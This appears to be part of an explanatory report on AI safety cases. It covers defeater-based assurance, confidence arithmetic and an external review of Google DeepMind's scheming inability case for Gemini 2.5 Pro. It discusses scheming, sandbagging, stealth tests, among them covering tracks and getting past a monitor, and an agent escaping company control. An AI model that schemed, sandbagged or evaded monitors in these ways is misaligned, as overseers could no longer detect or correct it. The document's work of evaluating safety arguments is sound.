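If agent A did not fail on purpose, the company needs to make the reviewer's defeater false. It can do this by attaching an exact defeater, "agent A did not fail on purpose", and supporting it with an argument. When that argument succeeds, the reviewer's defeater becomes false and the claim about networks recovers. Another exploratory defeater would not be enough, because it could only make the reviewer's defeater unsupported, and an unsupported defeater still blocks the claim. Evidence can also make a claim false by contradicting it, as when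 a test that should have confirmed a program's correctness reveals a failure.

Authors can keep a defeated doubt in the case as a comment, so that later reviewers with the same doubt can find the answer. They can also write a whole eliminative argument by refuting an exact defeater of the top claim. Bloomfield and colleagues allow this but prefer positive arguments. In May 2024 their software did not yet implement the rules that make claims false, so users had to work out for themselves which claims were false.

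These rules are strict, since one unexamined doubt anywhere below the top claim leaves it unsupported. That is reasonable for a decision about release, because if the top claim is unsupported, the company has not shown that agent A is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to frontier AI, and adds that the order in which people investigate doubts affects safety. If a model is already in use and one doubt is fatal, investigating it early lets the company take the model offline sooner.

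Readers cannot tell from the rules how well a doubt was investigated. *Defeater Cards* (2026) reports that practitioners lack a systematic way to document how they find, evaluate and resolve defeaters. This makes cases hard to audit and lets a developer create false confidence, for example by closing difficult doubts with little explanation.

### Challenges in GSN

GSN has a similar feature, the dialectic extension. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists it among the changes in the current version. A reviewer draws a special arrow from a challenge to the disputed part of the diagram, which can itself be an arrow. In the industrial press example, a reviewer could accept the inspection report and the wording of the claim about the safety cage, but challenge the arrow between them because the inspector never looked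 at the back of the cage. In Assurance 2.0, the reviewer would attach the defeater to the node that holds the reasoning for that step.

In GSN, a large X marks a goal or arrow that a challenge has refuted. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, GSN has no "unsupported" status and no fixed rule for how a refuted goal affects the goals above it. The standard leaves that effect to expert judgement, on the assumption that the author will probably restructure the argument. Authors also decide whether to keep old challenges in the finished diagram.

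Bloomfield and colleagues prefer their own approach. It stops people who want the system to pass, and may be tempted to dismiss an open doubt, from quietly deciding that the doubt doesn't affect the top claim. GSN's looser approach is better at separating trivial challenges from serious ones. In Assurance 2.0, an unresolved complaint about a badly worded claim blocks the top claim just as an unresolved suspicion of sandbagging does.

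### Accepting a doubt as residual risk

Engineers can't remove every doubt. For example, they may design an aircraft system to survive the failure of one sensor, and have good historical evidence that this is enough, but two could still fail. Assurance 2.0 lets the safety argument's author accept such a doubt as a residual risk if they can show that the chance of being wrong to dismiss it, combined with the worst consequences, falls below a threshold for concern.

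Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks by severity. A significant risk is above the threshold, so the author must remove or reduce it. A minor risk is below the threshold on its own, but many of the same kind together might exceed it. For example, some programs check code without running it and ask a human to review the places they can't decide. One mistake by the human may be tolerable, but Bloomfield and Rushby write that "10 might be OK, but not 100". The author may keep a group of minor risks if their number and combined severity stay manageable. A risk is negligible if even many of the same kind would not matter.

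Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how a claim could turn out to be false after all this work. If every step is deductive, the parts fit together, and the premises are true, then the claim is true. Software can check that the parts fit, which leaves three sources of error:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(a step has a gap) + P(some evidence is misleading) + P(some reasoning is wrong)

Assurance 2.0 would accept small doubts about gaps and evidence as residual. It might occasionally accept a weak explanation for a step, but not a suspicion that the step itself is wrong, because a wrong step could have serious consequences.

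An accepted doubt counts as false, so it stops blocking the claim above. A company under pressure could therefore easily finish its case by calling the remaining doubts residual. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby leave the threshold for accepting a doubt to the best efforts of experts. Agent A's company could not reasonably accept the doubt about deliberate failure, because it doesn't know that the chance is small, and the consequences include the severe harm that the top claim rules out. The company might be able to accept this doubt if agent A had no connection to any network, because even a capable agent could then do much less.

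### From a measured claim to a useful one

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, from a useful claim, which states what it means. "Agent A failed the test" is a measured claim, which a reader can check against the testers' report. The company's argument needs the useful claim that "Agent A lacks the ability". An evidence incorporation block supports the measured claim, and a substitution block links it to the useful claim.

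They illustrate the danger in this step with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and counted the bullet holes in those that returned. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engine only 1.11, which seemed to favour armour on the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the data came only from planes that had survived. Planes could evidently return with many holes in the fuselage, while those with heavy engine damage had probably crashed, so he recommended armour on the engines. The measurements were correct, but the useful claim that people first drew from them was wrong.

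To judge how strongly evidence supports a useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby borrow measures from the philosophy of science. They don't rely only on the probability of the claim given the evidence, because that figure may be high merely because people already believed the claim. One alternative is a measure that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking codes during the war. For evidence E and claim C, it is

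log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The ratio compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A ratio of 1, which has a logarithm of zero, means the evidence doesn't help determine whether the claim is true.

Suppose that agent A would fail the test with probability 0.99 if it lacked the ability and 0.3 if it had it. The likelihood ratio for a failure is then 0.99/0.3 = 3.3, and its base-10 logarithm is 0.52. Now suppose that the second probability is 0.6 instead of 0.3, perhaps because the testers wrote poor prompts or because the agent might sandbag. The ratio halves to 1.65 and the logarithm falls to 0.22. Someone who initially thought agent A equally likely to have or lack the ability should, after seeing the same failure, be 77% confident that it lacks the ability in the first case and 62% confident in the second.

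To become 99% confident from the same starting point, this person would need a ratio of 99, which means a capable agent could fail only 1% of the time. Raising the 0.99 to 1 would make almost no difference, so the testers should work on getting a capable agent to pass.

Repeating the test may not help much either, because an agent that failed on purpose once would probably do so again, and bad prompts would weaken the second test as much as the first. Two failures would have a combined ratio of 3.3 × 3.3, or about 10.9, only if they were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even to someone who already knew the first result. For example, after a program has passed many tests, they would analyse its code instead of running more tests. Agent A's company could train the agent on the tasks, or have researchers look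 inside the model for signs of the ability.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't require numbers, so an assessor can use the measure informally by asking how surprising a failure would be if agent A had the ability, but someone still has to justify the answer. Engineers have theories for many established kinds of software test, but nobody has a comparable theory of how often a capable model fails a capability test. In their paper on where AI assurance might go wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI needs theories to get "from something measured to something useful". Until it has them, the 0.3 and the 0.6 in this example are guesses, and every inability argument depends on such a guess, even if it is unstated.

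### Adding up doubts

An argument can be sound and still leave its readers less than certain, because people may misjudge the evidence or the steps. Bloomfield and Rushby combine these uncertainties using a conservative rule they call the sum of doubts. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The doubt about the top claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims and assumptions at the bottom of the argument.

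Suppose an argument has four such claims, each held with 95% confidence. Each has a doubt of 5%, so the total doubt is at most 20%, and the rule guarantees only 80% confidence in the top claim. If the claims were independent, the confidence would be 0.95^4, or 81.5%. The sum of doubts, like the earlier sum over risk pathways, doesn't require independence.

The two calculations give similar answers only when the doubts are few and small. For six claims at 90%, the product is 53%, while the sum of doubts guarantees only 40%. Both calculations give low confidence for large arguments. If each step has four supporting claims and the argument has four levels of steps, there are 256 claims at the bottom. With 99% confidence in each, the product is less than 8%, and the sum of doubts gives no guaranteed minimum.

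Bloomfield and Rushby reject the apparent implication that an author could raise confidence by deleting evidence. They reply that a step which needed that evidence would no longer be deductive, so the author would have to repair it with a new side-claim or assumption that carries its own doubt. This holds only if a reviewer notices the gap, so they calculate confidence only for arguments that people have already judged sound. They cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the examples from 12 other proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and got implausible results from all of them.

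Bloomfield and Rushby attach little importance to the final number, which they use to compare parts of an argument and decide where more work would help most. If agent A's company had 99% confidence in three claims and 80% in a fourth, it should work on the fourth, since further work on the others could reduce the total doubt by at most three percentage points. A result of 80% doesn't mean that agent A has a 20% chance of causing severe harm, because agent A could still do no harm if one of the supporting claims were false.

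### Whether a trained model could meet the standard

Bloomfield and Rushby set this high standard because testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Catastrophic failures of commercial aircraft must be rarer than about one per billion hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for around 115,000 years.

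Engineers need far less testing because they already have reason to believe that the software contains few or no critical faults. If they are 95% confident that it contains none, then after *n* hours without failure, another 10*n* are likely. They can also begin with a few aircraft and use that experience to justify flying more. By the same reasoning, if the company knows only that agent A has completed two million sessions without a severe incident, the chance of another two million without one is only about even. To expect another 20 million, it would need to be 95% confident beforehand that agent A had no critical faults.

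For aircraft, this prior confidence comes from knowing how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of the system, its hazards and how the engineers have dealt with them. They wrote this mainly about conventional software, whose developers work from requirements to a design. In their 2022 report, they warn that it may be infeasible to work out afterwards why an AI system has the properties its developers claim, because the system lacks the structure that could explain them.

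They are blunter about current AI assurance. Because nobody understands in detail how a large trained model works, developers fall back on black-box methods, such as random testing and red-teaming, which in their view "deliver very low confidence". They also criticise safety plans in which the developer's only remedy is to adjust the model, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. Part of the assurance, they argue, has to come from the system around the model. They suggest several ways to provide it:

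- A guard can check the model's output as well as enforce operating limits. It works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one. For agent A, it could easily block changes to forbidden files, but finding a cleverly hidden security flaw may be as hard as writing one.
- A diverse secondary is a separately developed system that does the same job, so that the two outputs can be compared. Bloomfield and Rushby think this probably makes the system safer, but nobody can simply assume that the two will fail independently, so it adds less to confidence.
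- Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster.

They also prefer arguments based on physical limits over arguments based on probability. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. That argument is far more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. An argument based on the limits on agent A's access is of the same kind.

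*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* provides some support for this approach. In that paper, many defeaters that would be fatal to an inability argument on its own did less damage to a case that relied mainly on controls and other safeguards.

An obvious objection to Assurance 2.0 is that no frontier model could meet its standard. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say this, but the objection is hard to avoid if the case depends on the model's own properties. An indefeasible judgement is one that no credible new information would change. With a trained model, it is credible that someone will find a better prompt next month or discover an ability that nobody had tested for. A claim that agent A can't do something therefore remains open to revision, however carefully it was argued.

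Indefeasible confidence doesn't require perfect knowledge, which engineers lack even for conventional systems. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that engineers who divide a claim by hazard are really saying that they know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. A reviewer may accept the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete if a competent team diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This helps AI developers less than it helps aircraft engineers, for whom a diligent search is good evidence because they have a design to search and decades of accidents to learn from. AI developers have neither, and have not agreed on a method of hazard analysis.

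A better reply is that the top claim concerns the whole system. Agent A's company might reach nearly indefeasible confidence that the agent can't send data over the internet, because engineers understand the computer network even though they don't understand the model. But customers will run the code agent A writes, so the case would again depend on what the agent can hide from reviewers.

The standard may be sound even if every current model fails it. If nobody knew how to build a safe aircraft, a regulator should approve none. But companies and governments also have to choose between models and decide which safeguards to add, and a standard that every model fails doesn't help them do that. The record of unresolved doubts is more useful here, because it shows what the company would have to fix or find out. If the company goes ahead with agent A while some of those doubts are open, whoever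 approves the decision should say which ones they are accepting and why, and should not describe the case as indefeasible.

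## What defeater-based reviews found in published AI safety cases

Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce has used Assurance 2.0 in three studies to look for unresolved doubts in AI safety arguments. It examined a template in 2025, a published safety case for a real model in April 2026, and a fictional company's attempt to reuse that case in August 2026. Stephen Barrett led all three studies. Robin Bloomfield, one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the two later studies and commented on the first.

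### Numbers for a cyber argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Barrett's team, reworks the branch of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template that covers new kinds of attack. It turns the developer's promise to watch for such attacks into a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It divides this claim by stage, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model. It also adds a side-claim that there will be no delay between the stages.

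Each stage has its own evidence and its own side-claim, for example that a drill of the shutdown procedure resembled a real emergency. An assessor therefore has to supply seven probabilities. The team multiplied some invented ones:

(0.6 × 0.8) × (0.9 × 0.9) × (0.8 × 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.17

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum of doubts could not guarantee any confidence in the claim. The team then calculated what 95% confidence would require. If all seven probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 99.3% under either rule. The calculation covered only a small part of the template, and 95% might be far too low for a decision that could lead to a catastrophe.

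The 99.3% figure doesn't depend on the invented values, and it is hard to see how a developer could reach it. One of the seven probabilities is that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. A successful drill is weak evidence that they would, because nobody loses money in a drill.

The team also looked for a repeatable way to obtain such estimates. It adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. It replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The instances answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten percentage points. The final estimate gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed less between rounds.

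The team tried this on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, posted after the model's training data ended. The model's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasters', meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened, even though the humans had access to more recent news. The team then asked the model about eight doubts that Goemans and colleagues had listed. Its probabilities were 71% for the doubt that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, 67% for the doubt that developers have reasons not to shut a model down, and only 19% for the doubt that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation of each estimate was between four and seven percentage points.

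This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that its answers are right. Fifty instances of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. Someone eventually records the answer to a Metaculus question, but no one could check whether "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" came true. All the estimates except the one about scheming fell between 62% and 73%, so they do little to show which doubts are more pressing. The team expects developers to rely on human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

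A developer could use such estimates to decide which doubts to investigate first. The team advises starting with any that challenge the logic of the argument, followed by any that would force large changes to the argument or the system, since those changes could make earlier work useless. It ranks the rest by a score:

score = (probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort needed

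In the team's example, the doubt about detecting attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the doubt about executives scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer should investigate detection first. The gains in confidence are so small that they barely affect the result, although a developer can change the weights. The score also favours likely doubts over serious ones. At 19%, scheming would rank low unless someone had already classed it as a challenge to the logic, yet a scheming model could invalidate every test result in the case.

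The team found a harder problem with open-ended capabilities. Under Assurance 2.0, a developer that wants to accept a remaining doubt about its monitoring has to estimate how likely a new kind of attack is and how much damage it could do before anyone noticed. But the developer is relying on monitoring because nobody understands such attacks in advance. The team tentatively suggested putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing the attack.

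The team agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that such numbers are useful mainly for comparing parts of an argument. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined an argument about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) that the model, as used inside the company, is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Their argument depends on two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without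 overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it, and its ability to act on that knowledge.

The argument has this form:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

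If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the premises are H → (S and A) and not (S and A), and the conclusion is not H. The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. As with any argument from a precursor, the developer doesn't have to list every route to severe harm, provided the first premise is true.

Phuong and colleagues support the need for stealth by comparing the model with an employee. They argue that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled staff from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They cite expert consensus to support the need for situational awareness.

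The second premise rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to cover its tracks after breaking a rule, and in another it has to word forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. In nine of the situational awareness tests, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file.

Barrett and colleagues praise the argument for being unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its weaknesses. Google DeepMind had also released the tests for others to use.

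### What the reviewers disputed

Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. Each first read the safety case alone and noted any doubts. The team then checked the logic, modelled the system, worked out risk pathways, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases. As Leveson recommends, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

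The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than Google DeepMind intended. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but they couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research.

The reviewers had trouble establishing what the company was claiming. The top claim in the diagram covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while most of the text concerns only harm through scheming. The paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome.

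#### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers' main objection is to the first premise, which depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They offered two counterexamples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update. It crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.
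- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use. The code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Nobody in either company needed exceptional stealth. People had access to an important system, and the usual checks failed to stop a bad change.

CrowdStrike is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both were accidents, which weakens the comparison, since the safety case is mainly about deliberate harm. But if one accepted change can do billions of dollars of damage by accident, a model could do similar damage deliberately by submitting a change that looks like an ordinary mistake. It would have to fool only one review, which may take much less skill than sabotaging a company over many months. The examples don't prove that Google's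 checks would fail in the same way, but the safety case doesn't describe those checks in enough detail to show that they would work.

#### Abilities supplied by the surrounding system

The reviewers also argue that a model may not need these abilities itself, because the system around it can supply them. They describe a typical internal deployment as having eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Google DeepMind's tests mainly examined the language model.

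A prompt may give a model information it would otherwise need situational awareness to work out, and memory may let it collect more over many sessions. Software that links actions into long sequences may also let it cause harm in steps that each look innocent. Agent A's company would face the same problem if it tested the agent without the tools and memory that its engineers later add.

Some of the reviewers' pathways don't require stealth or situational awareness. In one, a safety researcher mistakenly gives a test environment powerful credentials and unrestricted internet access, and an agent uses them to establish itself outside the company's control. The agent would need to be capable of hacking and long-term planning, and stealth and situational awareness would help. The reviewers judged this pathway moderately plausible without further safeguards.

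The reviewers recommended that Google DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one. This would help if one of them is unnecessary for severe harm. It wouldn't help with pathways to harm that require neither, so the company would still have to defend the first premise or restrict the top claim.

#### How strong the test results are

Two reviewers weighed the evidence using the likelihood comparison that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They rated the evidence in words because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too closely related to combine.

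| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good guide to the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The evidence is therefore moderate for what happened in the tests and weak for the claims the safety case needs. Most of the support for the stealth claim comes from the tests on covering tracks and evading a monitor. A stealthy model might still fail the long-term rule-breaking test because it plans badly. In another test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected, which hardly supports a claim of inability.

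Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness are variations on the configuration-file task, so there are only about three distinct tests. A model could fail that task because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly. The two reviewers found this way of examining the evidence useful, but said the ratings themselves were not directly useful.

#### Three counter-cases

The reviewers gathered their objections into three counter-cases, each of which attacks something that the whole argument depends on.

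The first is that the tests can't justify the conclusion. Google DeepMind did nothing to rule out sandbagging, so a model that is aware of its situation but chooses not to act on that awareness would score the same as one that lacks it. The reviewers also repeat Bloomfield and Rushby's point that testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. This is correct, but it would defeat any frontier AI safety case that relied on tests, so it doesn't help separate good cases from bad ones. The objections about sandbagging and repetitive tests are more useful because the company could act on them.

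The second counter-case is that the argument relies too much on human oversight. A model works faster than an employee and may produce more than people can read. Its copies share weights, so they may share faults. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. Google DeepMind had raised several of these points but had not explained why the first premise still holds despite them.

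In the third, the reviewers object that the case contains evidence about the model but none about the organisation. Test results for one version may not apply after an update. A model used inside the company could tamper with the software that tests it. The case also gives no assurance that managers would resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight, or that the people responsible for safety are competent.

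The reviewers say that their counter-cases don't show that severe harm will occur. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the counter-cases leave the top claim unsupported but don't refute it. The reviewers also say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply from the company. The evaluation organisation METR had more contact with the developer when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

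### How much the search for defeaters contributed

Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters and mark 10 of them as doubts Google DeepMind had already noted. These include concerns that the model could act too fast for its overseers, that it might sandbag, and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. The company had called its own doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

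For these 10, the review mainly showed that the company had left known problems unresolved. The other 10 include some of the most substantive criticisms, such as those about the help a model could get from the surrounding system.

The structured method was only partly responsible for what the reviewers found. Many of the concerns were already evident when they first read the case, at least once they pooled their notes. Reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering found more. But they had all studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so even their first reading wasn't an ordinary one.

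The structured analysis helped the reviewers support their objections, but when they returned to those early notes at the end, they found several significant points it had not developed. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when the ability may be partial. Another was that an argument that relies on human oversight is a control argument, even if the developer calls it an inability argument.

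The review had no comparison group, so it can't show whether six similar people would have found as much in four person-months of ordinary peer review. A fair test would give the same safety case to several comparable teams, have only some of them record defeaters, and ask independent experts to judge which findings were correct and important.

The reviewers' attitude may matter more than their notation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers weren't strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe. This is one person's account. Any outside reviewer could take the same attitude without using Assurance 2.0.

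### Reusing the case for a robotics company

In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reported a twelve-week trial with a fictional company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy played the company's experts and decision-makers. They were mainly testing a way to show that decision-makers understand a safety case, but they first asked whether RobotCorp could use Google DeepMind's safety case.

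They decided that RobotCorp couldn't use the case as it stood. Google DeepMind's claim was about use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get when it buys the model. RobotCorp also had a much lower threshold for harm. It considered any death or a loss above $10 million unacceptable, while Barrett and colleagues had interpreted "severe" as a loss above $1 billion. Many of the doubts from the April review were also still unresolved.

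The team therefore wrote a new case. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team allowed half of this for harm that involves human malice and split the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming. The new case relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards around the agent, and less on the agent's inability to scheme.

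The team's table of defeaters has 18 entries, 17 of them unresolved. Eleven concern the inability argument inherited from Google DeepMind. These are some of the open ones:

| Defeater | What it challenges | Severity, according to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 target or assessed confidence in it | Top claim | Moderate |
| Using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Claim that the team has identified all residual risks | High |
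| Tools, memory and accumulated context may add stealth that the tested model lacked | Inability argument | High |
| The agent may recognise a test and change its behaviour | Inability argument | High |
| Both inability claims depend on the same kind of test | Inability argument | High |

The missing derivation arguably deserves more than a moderate rating. The team got 1 in 40,000 by halving the original target twice, so that figure has no better basis than the target. It would also be very hard to check, because RobotCorp would need about 120,000 independent three-month periods without such harm to show it at 95% confidence from experience alone. The target could still be a reasonable policy choice, but someone would have to explain why this level of risk is acceptable for robots that work beside people.

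The doubts changed the team's question from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay for more work on the safeguards and evidence. A company can reasonably answer the second question with an incomplete case. However, the team admits that it didn't compare the cost of that work with the expected benefit, and RobotCorp would need that comparison to decide. The trial also didn't show that RobotCorp could ever finish the case, since most of the evidence for its safeguards doesn't exist yet.

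The trial also suggests that a search for defeaters can miss risks that other methods find, such as comparison with another field's work on a similar problem. After a brainstorming session on defeaters, the team compared its case with British government guidance on employees who become a threat to their employer. The team realised it had not considered whether the agent might manipulate staff, help a malicious employee gain skills or give an outsider access to the company's systems. It had also said little about motivation, which the guidance lists as one of the conditions for harmful behaviour, because it had assumed that the agent was misaligned.

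### Defeaters written by language models

Searching for doubts takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have asked language models to do some of it. Gohar, Hunter, Lutz and Cohen reported early success with this in *CoDefeater* (2024). In the same year, Viger and colleagues published a larger set of 171 machine-written defeaters. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner used that set to study how people judge such defeaters.

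The defeaters concern two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each defeater was supposed to cover what is wrong, where in the argument the problem lies and why it matters. Two safety experts scored each part from 0 (absent or unsuitable) to 2 (specific and reasonable). One defeater for the CERN case was that the argument relies entirely on a single system to detect beam loss. It scored 2 for what is wrong and 2 for where the problem lies, but 1 for why it matters, because the explanation was too general.

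The experts often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the cruise control, the experts gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Given how often each expert used each score, chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so kappa was −0.024. The highest of the six kappa values was 0.442, for "where" in the same case.

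Both experts gave at least two-thirds of those 75 explanations the top score, and kappa tends to be low when most scores are the same, so the low kappa doesn't mean that the defeaters were bad. It does mean that one expert's opinion is a poor guide to which explanations another will find weak. The scores measure only how well the model described a problem, and a defeater can be specific and reasonable even if the real system doesn't have the fault.

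Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the scores, using only the defeaters on which the two experts had agreed. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of cases that the software finds. Such a tool could help a company sort through hundreds of machine-written defeaters, and it would apply the same standard every time. But it learned that standard from only two people, and its training left out the defeaters on which they disagreed.

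The software has a further problem with open-ended capabilities, because it scores a defeater's relevance partly by how closely its wording resembles that of the assurance case. If a reviewer of agent A pointed out a danger that the company had never considered, the case might contain no similar wording, and the software could give the doubt a lower score. A company that discarded low-scoring doubts might then lose the ones it most needed to address.

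Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon, who points out that some researchers use "defeater" for a hazard or a failure, when it originally meant a flaw in an argument. If Graydon is right, a general search for defeaters may not replace ordinary safety analysis. The possible failure of CERN's detector is a fact about the machine, and engineers would normally look for it whether or not anyone had written a safety case.

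A company with many doubts also has to record what it did about them. *Defeater Cards*, by Gohar, the other three *CoDefeater* researchers and two colleagues, proposes a standard form for this. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria. The form records who raised the doubt and their expertise, what prompted it, which version and part of the system it concerns, why it matters, how the company responded and what risk remains. It also keeps the arguments on each side, including those the company rejected.

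Google DeepMind's list of its own doubts would have been easier to assess in this form, because the company would have had to explain why it considered the remaining risks acceptable. The form doesn't guarantee a good explanation, though. Its designers tried it on two systems and left user studies for later.

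## Starting from the evidence in risk reports

Google DeepMind's researchers stated a conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reviewers asked whether the evidence supported it. An evidence-led argument instead starts from the available evidence, and its conclusion may be that the risk is high.

To turn its list of test results and logs into an evidence-led argument, agent A's company would have to write down what each item directly shows, how it could mislead, and how the statements fit together. For example, the logs show that nobody recorded a severe incident in two million sessions. Incidents could have happened without being noticed, so the company would also have to describe its monitoring. It could then say how much risk it thinks remains and which facts would change its mind.

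SCSC's method for building a GSN diagram from the evidence upwards is older and similar to this approach, but it ends in a top goal, whereas a risk report ends in an estimate of the risk, whatever that turns out to be.

### Greenblatt's case against safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the best-known argument for this change in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. Greenblatt defines a risk report as a review of the evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at an AI company, including the biggest problems with its processes and policies. A risk report therefore covers a company, while a safety case usually covers one system.

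Greenblatt's first objection to safety cases is that researchers who are trying to argue that a model is safe are less likely to look for evidence that it isn't. Haddon-Cave found the same confirmation bias in the Nimrod safety case. Greenblatt's remedy is to change the researchers' task rather than add a search for defeaters.

The other objection is that companies probably can't write good safety cases in time. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, Greenblatt thinks there is a less than 20% chance that they could show it is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. They would need to protect their models from the most capable governments' hackers, which few people expect them to manage by then, and to rule out scheming.

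Greenblatt illustrates the second difficulty with a rough calculation. Suppose that the limit on existential risk is 0.25% over a company's lifetime and that unusually favourable evidence has lowered the estimated chance of scheming to 3%. The company still has to reduce the risk by a factor of 12 (3/0.25), either with more evidence against scheming or by showing that it could control a model that schemes. Greenblatt thinks even 3% is optimistic.

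If companies can't meet the standard, Greenblatt expects them to write bad safety cases, and doubts that the complaint "that safety case was poorly done" would move anyone to strong action. People also disagree so much about AI risk that publishing the relevant facts may help them more than an argument for one conclusion.

A reader of the Redwood Research blog replied that a new name would hardly change what researchers write, because someone reluctant to report a dangerous capability in a safety case would be just as reluctant in a risk report. This is plausible if the same people write both documents under the same pressure.

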